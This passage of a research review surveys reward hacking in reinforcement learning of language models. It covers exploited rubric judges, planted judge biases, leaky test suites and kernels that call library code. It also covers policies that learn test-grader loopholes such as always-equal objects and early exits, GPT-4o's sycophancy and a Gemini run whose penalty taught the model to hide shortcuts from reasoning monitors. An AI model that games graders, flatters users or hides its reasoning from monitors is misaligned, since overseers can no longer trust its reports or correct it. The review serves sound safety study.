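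In 36% of the wrong credits, the output met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 35%, the judge credited something the output had implied but never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic. The bicarbonate rubric has a criterion with two parts, the steps of the calculation and the reduced dose. A judge that gave credit for the steps alone would raise the reward for the wrong dose from 0.32 to 0.45. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions.

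Mahmoud and colleagues looked for gaps in the rubrics by asking the panel to compare the original and trained models' outputs with and without the rubric. For the medical policy trained with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it. Without the rubric, the panel rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 2.91 points lower for conciseness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 0.85 lower for factual correctness.

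The rubrics' contents can explain much of this. About 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or certain formatting, and only 9% depended on the absence of errors or other undesirable content. During training, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The outputs became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this evidence is correlational, since they did not train a policy on rebalanced rubrics.

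No humans compared the two models' outputs, so it is uncertain whether the panel was right to prefer the original model. The largest drop was in conciseness, and some patients or doctors might accept a longer answer if it is more complete. The lower ratings for factual correctness are harder to dismiss. They also make Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench gains harder to interpret, because HealthBench too gives most of its weight (76%) to what an answer contains, and Gunjal and colleagues used the judge that Mahmoud and colleagues found weak.

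One proposed remedy is to average several judges. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes hiding a random part of each rubric at every step, and *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing rubrics before training.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be measured without a reference judge. They sampled outputs with the rubric in the policy's prompt, then compared how likely the policy was to write those outputs with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. Within each run, this measure correlated at 0.91 or higher with the panel's rubric score, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. A developer could use it to decide when to stop training, but not to detect that the rubric itself is incomplete.

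### Planted biases

A real judge has many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell when a policy began to exploit one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted one bias at a time. An ordinary judge scored each output against its rubric, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the output had a chosen feature:

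$$r = r_{\text{judge}} + 0.5\,b, \qquad b \in \{0, 1\}$$

The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the output itself and a specific format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each bonus on instruction-following prompts and on HealthBench. They defined the start of exploitation as the step when both the average bonus and the feature's frequency among high-scoring outputs had passed set thresholds.

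| Rewarded feature | Start on instruction-following prompts | Start on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Blessing phrases | Not exploited | Step 68 |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | Step 460 |
| Specific format | Step 301 | Not exploited |

Wang and colleagues link how soon exploitation started to how often the feature appeared in good outputs during the first 60 steps. They divided the odds of the feature appearing in an output with an ordinary score above 0.5 by the odds of it appearing in a worse one. On HealthBench, this ratio was 1.02 for blessing phrases, 0.91 for the particular words and 0.57 for self-praise. On the instruction-following prompts, it was 1.09 for the words, 0.86 for the format and 0.53 for self-praise. In both cases, exploitation started sooner when the ratio was higher. Similarly, Egashira and colleagues' trigger phrases spread along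 with correct answers when they accompanied them.

Six runs are too few to distinguish this explanation from a simpler one, that policies first exploit the features they already produce often. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two unexploited features were too rare in their settings. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested the role of frequency with judges that compare maths answers to a reference. They taught a small policy to write various empty or meaningless answers at controlled rates, then multiplied each answer type's frequency by the rate at which the judge accepted it. For example, an answer type that makes up 2% of outputs and is accepted 60% of the time would earn about three undeserved rewards per step of 256 outputs. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the answer type with the highest product. The acceptance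 rate alone correctly predicted which type would be exploited first in only six of them.

Lyu and colleagues also found that the time before exploitation was roughly inversely proportional to this product. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, every detected feature earned the same bonus, so under this account the features differed mainly in frequency. The two explanations are compatible, because a feature that accompanies good outputs becomes more frequent during training.

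The planted biases made the models worse. Training without a bonus raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. Arena-Hard scores did not reliably reflect such damage. Among the models trained on instruction-following prompts, the one rewarded for self-praise scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard and the one trained without a bonus scored 8.5, even though the self-praise model did much worse on a rule-based test of following instructions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge gives higher scores for some of the same habits.

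They also built an agent to find when exploitation began from training logs. It could read the prompts, rubrics, outputs and total scores but did not know which feature earned a bonus. The agent compared early outputs with late ones, guessed at a shortcut, wrote code to count it, and narrowed down when the count began to rise. Over the six runs with exploitation, its estimates were off by an average of 20 steps, compared with 33 to 70 for general coding agents given the same logs. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. The comparison did not include runs without exploitation, so it did not measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

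### When a cheap judge is enough

Plesner and colleagues' conclusion seems to conflict with the other studies, but the experiments differed in judges, length and measures of success.

| Study | Training judge | Steps | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | 12 judges, many of them cheap | 101 | Stronger judges with the same rubrics | Two cheap choices averaged 1–3 points below the best |
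| Mahmoud and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | At least 450 | Stronger judges with the same rubrics | Training score rose while the panel's score levelled off |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B | At least 450 | Stronger judges with and without rubrics | Better with the rubric, worse without it |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3 judges trained on the reference judge's scores | Up to 1,200 | Reference judge, and reading the outputs | Exploitation, sometimes of both judges |
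| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-27B with a planted bias | Exploitation began at 68–478 | The same judge without the bias | Exploitation in six of eight runs |

Cheap judges can be accurate. GPT-OSS-20B was among the cheapest judges that Plesner and colleagues used, at $0.08 per 1,000 tasks, but it agreed with Mahmoud and colleagues' panel on more than 90% of criteria. GPT-4o-mini, the judge that Mahmoud and colleagues' policy exploited, agreed with the panel on 76% to 83%. Training also failed with the weakest of Plesner and colleagues' judges. Their results with cheap judges mostly reflect how good inexpensive models had become by 2026, and are not evidence that a judge's quality is unimportant.

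Their runs also ended before most of the failures in the other studies began. The medical policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the weak judge reached its best HealthBench score at step 200, with steps of roughly the same size (at most 139 prompts, compared with 120). Of the six planted biases that policies exploited, four took more than 101 steps. The strategy of refusing and inventing a policy succeeded only after 700 or more steps. By Lyu and colleagues' rule, a short run reveals only the flaws that a policy triggers often from the start, and rarer flaws appear later. Even Mahmoud and colleagues' strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, may not be safe in longer training, since Liu and colleagues' policy learned to fool the same model when it was the reference judge.

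The measure of success may matter most. Plesner and colleagues' reference judges used the same rubrics as the training judges, so they could not penalise anything the rubrics left out. Mahmoud and colleagues found the preference for the original model, their most worrying result, only when they removed the rubric. Plesner and colleagues also compared each judge with the best of the others, so a fault that appeared in every policy would not have widened the gap. They do not claim that their findings extend to longer training. A direct test would continue the same runs for several hundred more steps and have people compare the outputs without seeing the rubric.

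## Faults in verifiable rewards and what models learn from them

A fair comparison with judges has to count the errors in tests and other verifiable rewards. Some of these errors do almost no harm in training, while others train the policy to avoid the task.

### How a test suite goes wrong

Suppose a model must write a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list, and raises an error if there isn't one. The test suite checks that [3, 1, 2] gives 2 and that [5, 9] gives 5. A program that sorts the list and returns the next-to-last item passes both tests, but for [4, 4, 1] it returns 4 instead of 1. The suite accepts the program because no test contains a repeated number.

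Suppose another suite for the same task checks that [7] raises an error with the message "list too short". A correct program whose message is "need two different numbers" fails, even though the task didn't specify the wording. If no program in a group uses the expected words, the policy learns nothing from the task.

Unlike the artificially flipped test results in Plesner and colleagues' experiment, these errors recur whenever the policy writes the same program.

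### What audits have found

Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which an attacker found wrong code changes that passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified (18.4% with a single attempt per task) and at least 25.0% of the tasks from R2E-Gym, another collection of coding tasks for agents. Adding tests can create the opposite fault, where correct code fails. When language models wrote tests to repair these suites, 61.9% of the new tests wrongly rejected the reference solution.

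In February 2026, OpenAI said that many of the SWE-bench Verified tests it had audited were over-specific and rejected correct solutions, as Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Such faults also affect comparisons between rewards, because researchers use this benchmark to decide which reward trained the better policy.

The proof checker Lean certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't check whether the statement expresses the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi report that an audit of five collections of formal problems found some statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

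An audit of fixed outputs can show that a wrong program passes, but not how often a policy will write that program, whether training will make it more common, or whether the policy will get worse at other tasks. The attacker in the SWE-bench audit searched for wrong programs that pass, and an ordinary policy may never write them. A policy may also learn to write wrong programs that no auditor thought of. Gupta and Joshi suspect that audits understate how often policies produce exploitable errors, but say that nobody has measured this directly during training.

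### Searching for faults and screening them out

Fuzzing finds bugs by giving a program many awkward inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies it to reward checkers. Ray wrote deliberately buggy checkers for arithmetic answers, structured tool calls and small Python functions, then generated wrong outputs aimed at those bugs. The buggy checkers accepted 83% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong functions, while strict versions accepted none. These rates depend on the bugs and outputs Ray chose, so they don't estimate how often real checkers fail.

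The code checker accepted 55% of wrong programs when it counted printed text as a correct result. Requiring the function to return the value lowered this to 26%, and then adding hidden tests lowered it to zero. For tool calls, checking argument values brought the largest improvement, cutting the share of wrong calls accepted from 75% to 37%.

Ray also ran existing checkers on some of the generated outputs. Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of which mentioned the right value without presenting it as the final answer. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, and neither checker rejected any of the 40 correct answers. But the stricter one could read only 76 of the 100 outputs, versus 90 for Math-Verify, so it might reject correct answers in formats that this small set didn't include. A third checker, for tool calls, accepted none of 80 wrong outputs, but only because it couldn't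 read any of them. A low false-positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many outputs the checker could read.

In *CodeMidas*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, which Ray did not do, and first screened their tasks for both kinds of fault. They made the tasks by removing working features from open-source projects, and asked agents to rebuild them. Another agent wrote the tests by running the original code, then reviewed them for requirements missing from the task description, such as the exact wording of an error message. A coding agent attempted each task four times, and a reviewing agent looked for wrong solutions that passed and correct ones that failed. The researchers rejected tasks with either fault.

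A policy trained on 3,000 screened tasks solved 19.1% of problems on DeepSWE, a benchmark of software repairs, while one trained on about 8,000 unscreened tasks solved 17.1%. On held-out tasks from the screened collection, they solved 43.2% and 40.2%, respectively. Better tests may explain only part of the difference, because the screening also removed tasks with leaked solutions and tasks that a strong model always or never solved. Tasks of the second kind often give GRPO little signal.

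### Training on a leaky suite

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, isolated the effect of naturally occurring faults in a preregistered experiment, with the main questions and criteria fixed before data collection. Zhang trained the small open model Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP tasks, using either the original tests (the leaky suite, about three per task) or only the additional tests from MBPP+ (the repaired suite, about 105 per task). Everything else was the same: GRPO with eight programs per group, no KL penalty, 400 steps, and five random seeds for each suite.

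Zhang then tested the policies on 292 held-out tasks, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval. The policies wrote eight programs for each task, and Zhang graded all of them with the additional tests.

Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the leaky suite than with the repaired one. On the held-out tasks, the policies trained on the leaky suite were only 0.20 points worse, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points better to 0.74 points worse. Zhang had set 1.5 points as the largest acceptable loss, and the upper bound on the loss was 0.75. The policies trained on the repaired suite had almost no advantage, even though the evaluation used the same kind of tests as their reward.

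These bounds are less reassuring because training improved both sets of policies by only about 2 points on the held-out tasks. A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain. The experiment is good evidence that the leak didn't ruin training, but it can't rule out a loss that would matter in a longer run or one with larger gains.

Zhang examined all 2,821 apparent false positives, programs that had earned a reward from the original tests but failed the additional ones, and judged 47.6% of them to be wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as a time limit, an input that the task didn't allow, or an additional test that rejected correct code, so the repaired suite also had faults.

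Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models, from the DeepSeek and Llama families, and the average held-out loss again stayed within the limit. In 800-step runs with these models, using three seeds for each suite, Zhang found no growth in the share of rewarded programs that were false positives. This result is less certain for the Llama model, because its runs would probably have missed a rise of about four points. All the models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and all the tasks were short, so the findings may not carry over to large agents working on whole software projects.

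### Why the leak did so little damage

The policies already made these mistakes before training. In the main experiment, false positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Zhang also sampled programs from the untrained models on the tasks with the most persistent faults. In 9 of 11 cases, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common before training as after it among wrong programs that passed the original tests. Zhang concludes that the suite rewarded existing errors and that the policy did not learn to look for new ones.

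Under GRPO, a wrong program that passed also got no more reinforcement than a correct one in the same group. Suppose a group contains four correct programs, one wrong program that passes and three that fail. The five passing programs each get an advantage of 0.77 and the three failures get −1.29, so the update reinforces the wrong program as strongly as each correct one. In groups where only wrong programs pass, the update reinforces only wrong code. These made up 11.9% of the groups in which at least one program passed, so the leak did push the policy towards wrong code on some tasks.

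Wrong answer keys did much more damage in Zhu and Kang's experiment, where J was negative on mislabelled questions. A test suite that only lacks tests still accepts every correct program, so its true-positive rate is 1 and J can't fall below zero, however many wrong programs it accepts. An over-specific test rejects correct programs, so J can fall below zero, but Zhang's experiment did not test that fault separately.

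Finally, the wrong programs shared no obvious trick. On the task with the most persistent fault, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, and a search of the false positives found no signs of deliberate exploitation. Returning the wrong item from a list with repeated numbers earns an undeserved reward only on a task whose tests omit that case, whereas Egashira and colleagues' policies could earn one on any problem by writing a single trigger word.

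### Kernels that call the library

Models learn a shortcut much more easily when it works on nearly every task. GPU kernels are low-level routines that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor, and developers write new ones to make models run faster. In *TritonRL*, Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write kernels in the Triton language. The tests compare a generated program's output with that of a reference program written in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. A program that uses PyTorch's existing modules for the calculation therefore passes, even though it doesn't contain the requested kernel.

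The researchers added a stricter check that combines rules for detecting such calls with a language-model judge that looks for missing or trivial computation. They graded several models with and without this check. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which at least one of ten programs passed.

| Model | Single operations, without / with the check | Combined operations, without / with the check |
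|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no kernel training | 25 / 23 | 56 / 0 |
| AutoTriton | 87 / 57 | 94 / 1 |
| TritonRL | 81 / 78 | 77 / 23 |

AutoTriton is another group's model, trained on correctness tests and simpler rules about syntax. On combined operations, nearly all of its apparent success came from programs that the stricter check rejected. Qwen3-8B used similar shortcuts without any kernel training, so they can arise without reinforcement learning on kernels. But AutoTriton's training seems to have made them more common. On 49% of the combined tasks, its base model wrote at least one program that the stricter check accepted as a real kernel, whether or not the program was correct. AutoTriton did so on only 11%. AutoTriton had also learned from example programs before reinforcement learning, so the reward may not be the only cause.

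The stricter check helped when Woo and colleagues used it in training, but the size of its effect is uncertain. Starting from AutoTriton's base model, their method solved 17% of the combined tasks under the stricter check, and AutoTriton solved 1%. Their training also used different examples and rewarded the model's planning and code separately. The same check graded the final models, which may have favoured those trained with it. Even TritonRL lost most of its apparent success on these tasks under the check, so the shortcut had not disappeared.

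A logic benchmark that Gupta and Joshi describe has a similar weakness. The model must infer a general rule from labelled examples, but the checker tests only whether the answer produces the right labels. Models trained with verifiable rewards listed the labels instead of inferring the rule, in one case on up to 74% of the hard problems.

### Constraints met at the expense of the answer

A checker can measure something correctly and still be a poor reward. In verifiable instruction following, a prompt combines a request with constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) give an example from DeepSeek V4 Pro in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. When told to include exactly five numbers in an explanation, the model replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The checker gave this reply full credit, but judges rated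 it 2.00 out of 10 as an answer to the request, compared with 9.33 for the model's reply without the constraint.

To see what models learn from this reward, the researchers trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO on about 95,000 such prompts. Across five set-ups, the average share of test prompts on which the models met the constraints rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while average response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the quality, so these scores depend on a model's grading. The smallest model's average response also shrank from 485 tokens to 152, which is an independent sign that something had gone wrong. Quality fell even on prompts where the model had already met the constraints before training, so meeting more constraints doesn't fully explain the loss.

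The researchers' correction, CALIF, adds information about whether a response fits the request. It uses the frozen starting model to compute ℓ, the average log-probability per token of the response when that model sees the request without the constraints. A bare list of numbers is an unlikely reply to a request for an explanation, so its ℓ is low. Before training, the starting model writes one response with the constraints and one without. Their values, ℓ₀ and ℓ₁, mark the ends of the desired range. If v is the share of constraints met, the reward is

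$$r = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ v + 0.1 \text{ (or 0 if } v = 0) & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

This is the usual case, in which ℓ₀ is no higher than ℓ₁. The bonus is small, but GRPO magnifies it when the responses in a group otherwise earn equal rewards.

The upper limit matters because text can also be too predictable. When Yoon and colleagues instead gave a bonus that kept rising with likelihood, the smallest model filled its responses with repeated phrases. Their average length reached 1,677 tokens, and their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. With CALIF, average quality over the five set-ups was 4.59, slightly above its starting value. The share of prompts with the constraints met rose to 34.6%, but the correction removed more than half of the gain in meeting constraints.

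The researchers also replaced the likelihood bonus with one from a judge. A response earned a bonus of 0.1 if it met at least one constraint and the judge scored it above the judge's average score. Each cell shows the percentage of prompts for which the constraints were met, then response quality.

| Source of the bonus | Tülu 3 8B | Qwen3-4B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| CALIF | 29.8 / 5.23 | 43.3 / 4.95 |
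| The starting model as judge | 28.1 / 4.64 | 39.3 / 5.23 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B as judge | 26.9 / 5.43 | 41.0 / 5.32 |

The stronger judge produced the best quality scores, and CALIF met more constraints. The quality comparison may favour the judges, because they used the same grading instructions in training as the final evaluation. CALIF beat both judges on all nine measures taken from other instruction-following benchmarks with the Tülu model, and on six of them with Qwen. CALIF also needs no separate judge. But every judge here supplemented a constraint checker, so the results are little evidence of how a judge would do alone.

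### Learning what the grader accepts

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) studied what a policy learns before it starts to exploit a grader. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct with GRPO on about 3,200 programming problems, using incomplete tests with three planted loopholes. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, end the test run early, or use a configuration file to change how the tests ran. The prompts didn't mention the loopholes. The pass rate on the incomplete tests climbed to 86%, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%.

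At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the policy a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the grader would accept it, and how it might exploit a gap in the grading. Two other models scored the replies. By the researchers' threshold, the policy could assess correctness by step 27, predict the grader's verdict by step 47, and describe a loophole by step 103. It began sustained exploitation, in at least a quarter of its outputs, only at step 164.

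The replies helped predict later exploitation. Beigi and colleagues measured the share of exploits for which the policy answered all three questions well. Some checkpoints scored high on this measure while exploiting the tests in fewer than 5% of outputs, and 20 steps later they exploited the tests in 37% of outputs on average. However, the questions are directly about the grader, so they may draw out reasoning that the policy would not have produced unprompted.

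At about step 180, the researchers switched some copies of the policy to a correct reward. Exploitation fell from 40% of outputs to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the policy could still explain the loopholes nearly as well as before. When the researchers restored the faulty reward after 80 steps, exploitation returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Low exploitation under a repaired reward therefore doesn't show that the policy has lost the ability to exploit loopholes. When the researchers instead closed only two of the three loopholes, the policy concentrated on the third.

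These loopholes are more blatant than a missing test case, and the researchers put them there on purpose. If a policy can edit the tests or the software that runs them, it can also learn to overwrite the grader.

### Finding faults before training

Faults in a test suite are easier to find and fix than faults in a judge because the suite's rules are written down. Anyone can run the tests on a suspicious output and trace why it passed. Once a developer adds the missing test, the suite will reject that wrong program in every later run. A judge's weaknesses are not written down, and retraining it to reject one kind of empty answer can still leave it accepting others.

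Sampling from an untrained model can reveal a fault if the model already triggers it. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, measured the share that failed the additional ones. This share predicted where false positives would occur in training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the 77 tasks that the samples flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. About half of all false positives came from the test suites for 18 tasks, so a developer could concentrate repairs there. Programs written during training revealed faults in 74 tasks that the samples had not flagged.

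Sampling would also have revealed the PyTorch shortcut, which Qwen3-8B used without any kernel training. Sampling is less likely to reveal tricks that the policy rarely uses at first, such as returning an object that counts as equal to anything. Finding those in advance takes a deliberate search, such as fuzzing.

Sampling can expose a judge's faults too, but a better grader is then needed to identify which of the accepted outputs are wrong. For ordinary code, a larger test suite identifies many of the wrong outputs. The kernel and instruction-following faults were harder to measure because they involved requirements that the original checkers left out, so both groups of researchers used a language model as a judge.

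## What developers report from training their own models

Most policies in the experiments so far had 1 to 32 billion parameters, and few runs lasted more than 1,500 steps. AI companies train much larger models for longer, then release them to millions of people, so their papers and incident reports cover conditions that academic experiments can't reproduce. But companies rarely repeat a training run with only the reward changed, and they choose what to disclose.

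### Rules for reasoning in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero entirely on rule-based rewards. A maths answer had to match the answer key, code had to pass test cases, and a format reward of equal weight checked that the model put its reasoning inside the required tags. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives two reasons for not using neural reward models on these tasks. The developers had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale training, and retraining a reward model takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process.

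DeepSeek's rule-based rewards kept working through a long training run. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 outputs per step, or about 5.3 million outputs, and its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Every 400 steps, the developers replaced the reference copy in the KL penalty with the current policy, so the penalty did not keep the policy close to its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, learned rewards failed once a policy had moved far enough from its start. DeepSeek did not publish a matching run with a learned reward, so we can't tell how much sooner one would have failed.

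R1-Zero also had faults that the rules did not penalise. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and general questions. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for language consistency, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language.

DeepSeek tested this score by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Without the score, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, the language stayed consistent, maths results were about the same, and coding results fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the small loss because people find the output easier to read. Developers rarely publish both sets of results from such a comparison, but this one used a model far smaller than R1.

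### A rising reward and falling Codeforces results

DeepSeek still used reward models for requests without a checkable answer. One graded helpfulness and learned from 66,000 pairs of answers compared by an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, so in effect it copied that model's preferences. To limit known biases, the developers asked DeepSeek-V3 about each pair four times with the answers in random order, kept only pairs with a clear difference in score, and made sure that preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall. A second reward model graded safety and learned from responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labeled safe or unsafe.

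R1's final stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, and the developers used the preference rewards only in the last 400. They had found that training longer on these rewards could lead the model to exploit them. A graph in the paper shows the helpfulness reward rising during training while the model's performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, falls.

DeepSeek presents this as reward hacking, but the graph doesn't fully establish that. The helpfulness model was trained only on questions that didn't require reasoning, and it wasn't meant to measure programming skill. The graph shows that coding ability fell during training for a higher preference reward, but not whether answers to ordinary requests became less helpful. Testing that would require a separate measure of helpfulness, like the gold model in Gao and colleagues' experiments. A run of the same length without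 the preference reward would also have helped, because a model can lose some coding ability just from training on other things.

Either way, training a model with a reward that covers one part of its work can damage another part, and the reward curve does not show the damage.

DeepSeek also tested R1's general answers on Arena-Hard, whose prompt format it had used to collect the helpfulness labels. A different model judged the answers, but the test was still close to the reward model's learned preferences, so it was poorly suited to finding faults in them.

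### The policy as its own judge

By 2026 DeepSeek had stopped using this kind of reward model but still used scores. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a family of models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, describes rubrics and a judge for tasks that are hard to verify.

| Model | Maths and code | General requests |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Answer keys and test cases | Not trained on them |
| R1 | Answer keys and test cases | Reward models for helpfulness and safety |
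| V4 | Rules and test cases | A judge with rubrics |

In V4, the policy also acts as the judge. DeepSeek calls it a generative reward model and trains it by reinforcement learning to grade as well as to answer. This addresses one of the R1 paper's objections to reward models, the resources needed to retrain them, because the judge improves along with the policy. DeepSeek describes the resulting scores as highly robust and says the method needs only a small, varied set of human annotations.

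Self-judging went badly in several of the smaller experiments. Training the judge on cases with known verdicts helped Dash and colleagues. DeepSeek's human annotations may help in the same way, but it's hard to tell because the description of the method doesn't include a comparison with the older reward models or the number of annotations.

DeepSeek also changed how the different rewards meet. R1's last stage combined rule-based and preference rewards in one run. For V4, the company trained separate specialists for different domains, each with its own prompts and rewards, and then merged more than ten of them into one model by distillation. The final model, or student, writes outputs and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities on them. It minimises

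$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_i\right)$$

where π is the student, πᵢ is specialist i, and wᵢ is that specialist's weight.

This formula contains no reward. A preference reward for chat can't worsen a coding specialist that never trained on it, and DeepSeek says that distillation largely avoids the losses that often come with mixed reinforcement learning. However, distillation doesn't remove exploitation, because if a specialist had learned to flatter its judge, the student would learn to copy that too.

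The released model does game some tasks, as in Yoon and colleagues' example of the five bare numbers. *Why do models task game*, an outside investigation, found that the model's tendency to game a task depends on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability, and on whether it gets points for partial success. The gaming is therefore unlikely to be a crude habit. But both studies examined the finished model, so they can't show which reward, if any, taught it to game tasks.

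*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the training or data preparation of the open-weight models Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. GLM-5's developers, for example, defined criteria for chat and role-playing that include creativity, coherence and consistency over long dialogues. The survey adds that developers often document these practices only partly.

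Over two generations of models, DeepSeek kept using tests for maths and code and used judged scores elsewhere, although it had good reason to avoid tests that were slow or scarce. This is some evidence that a judge would have done worse on maths and code, but it doesn't prove it, because DeepSeek may have kept the tests partly out of habit or because it already had them.

### User ratings in GPT-4o

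A developer with many users can also train on their ratings. Because people give these ratings, no judge model can misread an answer, but users may give a thumbs-up only because they liked what they read.

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and started restoring the previous version the next day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI reported that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

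OpenAI later gave a longer account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The account gives no weights, but an invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a candid answer gets 0.8 from the primary reward and 0.4 from user ratings, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. The candid answer wins on the primary reward alone. But if user ratings make up 30% of the total, the candid answer gets 0.68 and the flattering one 0.69, so training favours the flattering answer even though the primary reward hasn't changed.

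OpenAI calls this an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, and the company did not publish training runs that isolate the effect of user ratings. The update is therefore good evidence that combining rewards and other changes can cause problems that the individual changes do not, but weaker evidence about user ratings in particular.

Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which cover areas such as maths, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. So did its A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new model. But the A/B tests measure signals such as thumbs-up ratings, preferences between two answers, and usage. A model that had learned to please raters would do well on them for the same reason it did well in training. A similar problem arose when Mahmoud and colleagues' judges evaluated a policy with the rubric it had trained on.

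OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released the update anyway because users in the A/B tests liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy evaluations and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics are good.

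Liu and colleagues also found their policies' worst behaviour by reading outputs, after the scores had failed to reveal it. OpenAI's case shows that a company can have this kind of warning and still base its decision on the numbers.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and developers can read it to look for signs of exploitation. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a small Google training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details.

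| Measure | Change over training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions that go with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Terms related to hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who monitored the run by searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have thought the penalty was working, but the solutions looked worse.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, every 1,000 shortcuts at the start would have become about 1,260 by the end. The number the model took without mentioning them would have roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459, while the number it mentioned would have fallen by only about 10%, from 888 to about 801. The 61% fall is in the frequency of certain terms, so much of it may come from the model using fewer of those terms when it did discuss a shortcut.

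Group-relative training helps explain this outcome. Suppose a passing solution earns 1, and the penalty subtracts 0.5 if the reasoning mentions a shortcut. In a group of three outputs, an honest attempt that fails gets 0, a shortcut mentioned in the reasoning gets 0.5, and an unmentioned shortcut gets 1. Their advantages are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The update reinforces only the unmentioned shortcut, even though the penalty was meant to discourage both shortcuts.

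Google could check this explanation against a similar run in which the penalty was computed without the reasoning. In that run, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This comparison makes the incident better controlled than most that developers report, though the run was small.

The size of the effect may depend on the model. Cheng (2026), who drew attention to the figures, notes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini models tend to be better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning. A model with less control might be less able to drop the telltale words, but Google's result doesn't show whether that is true.

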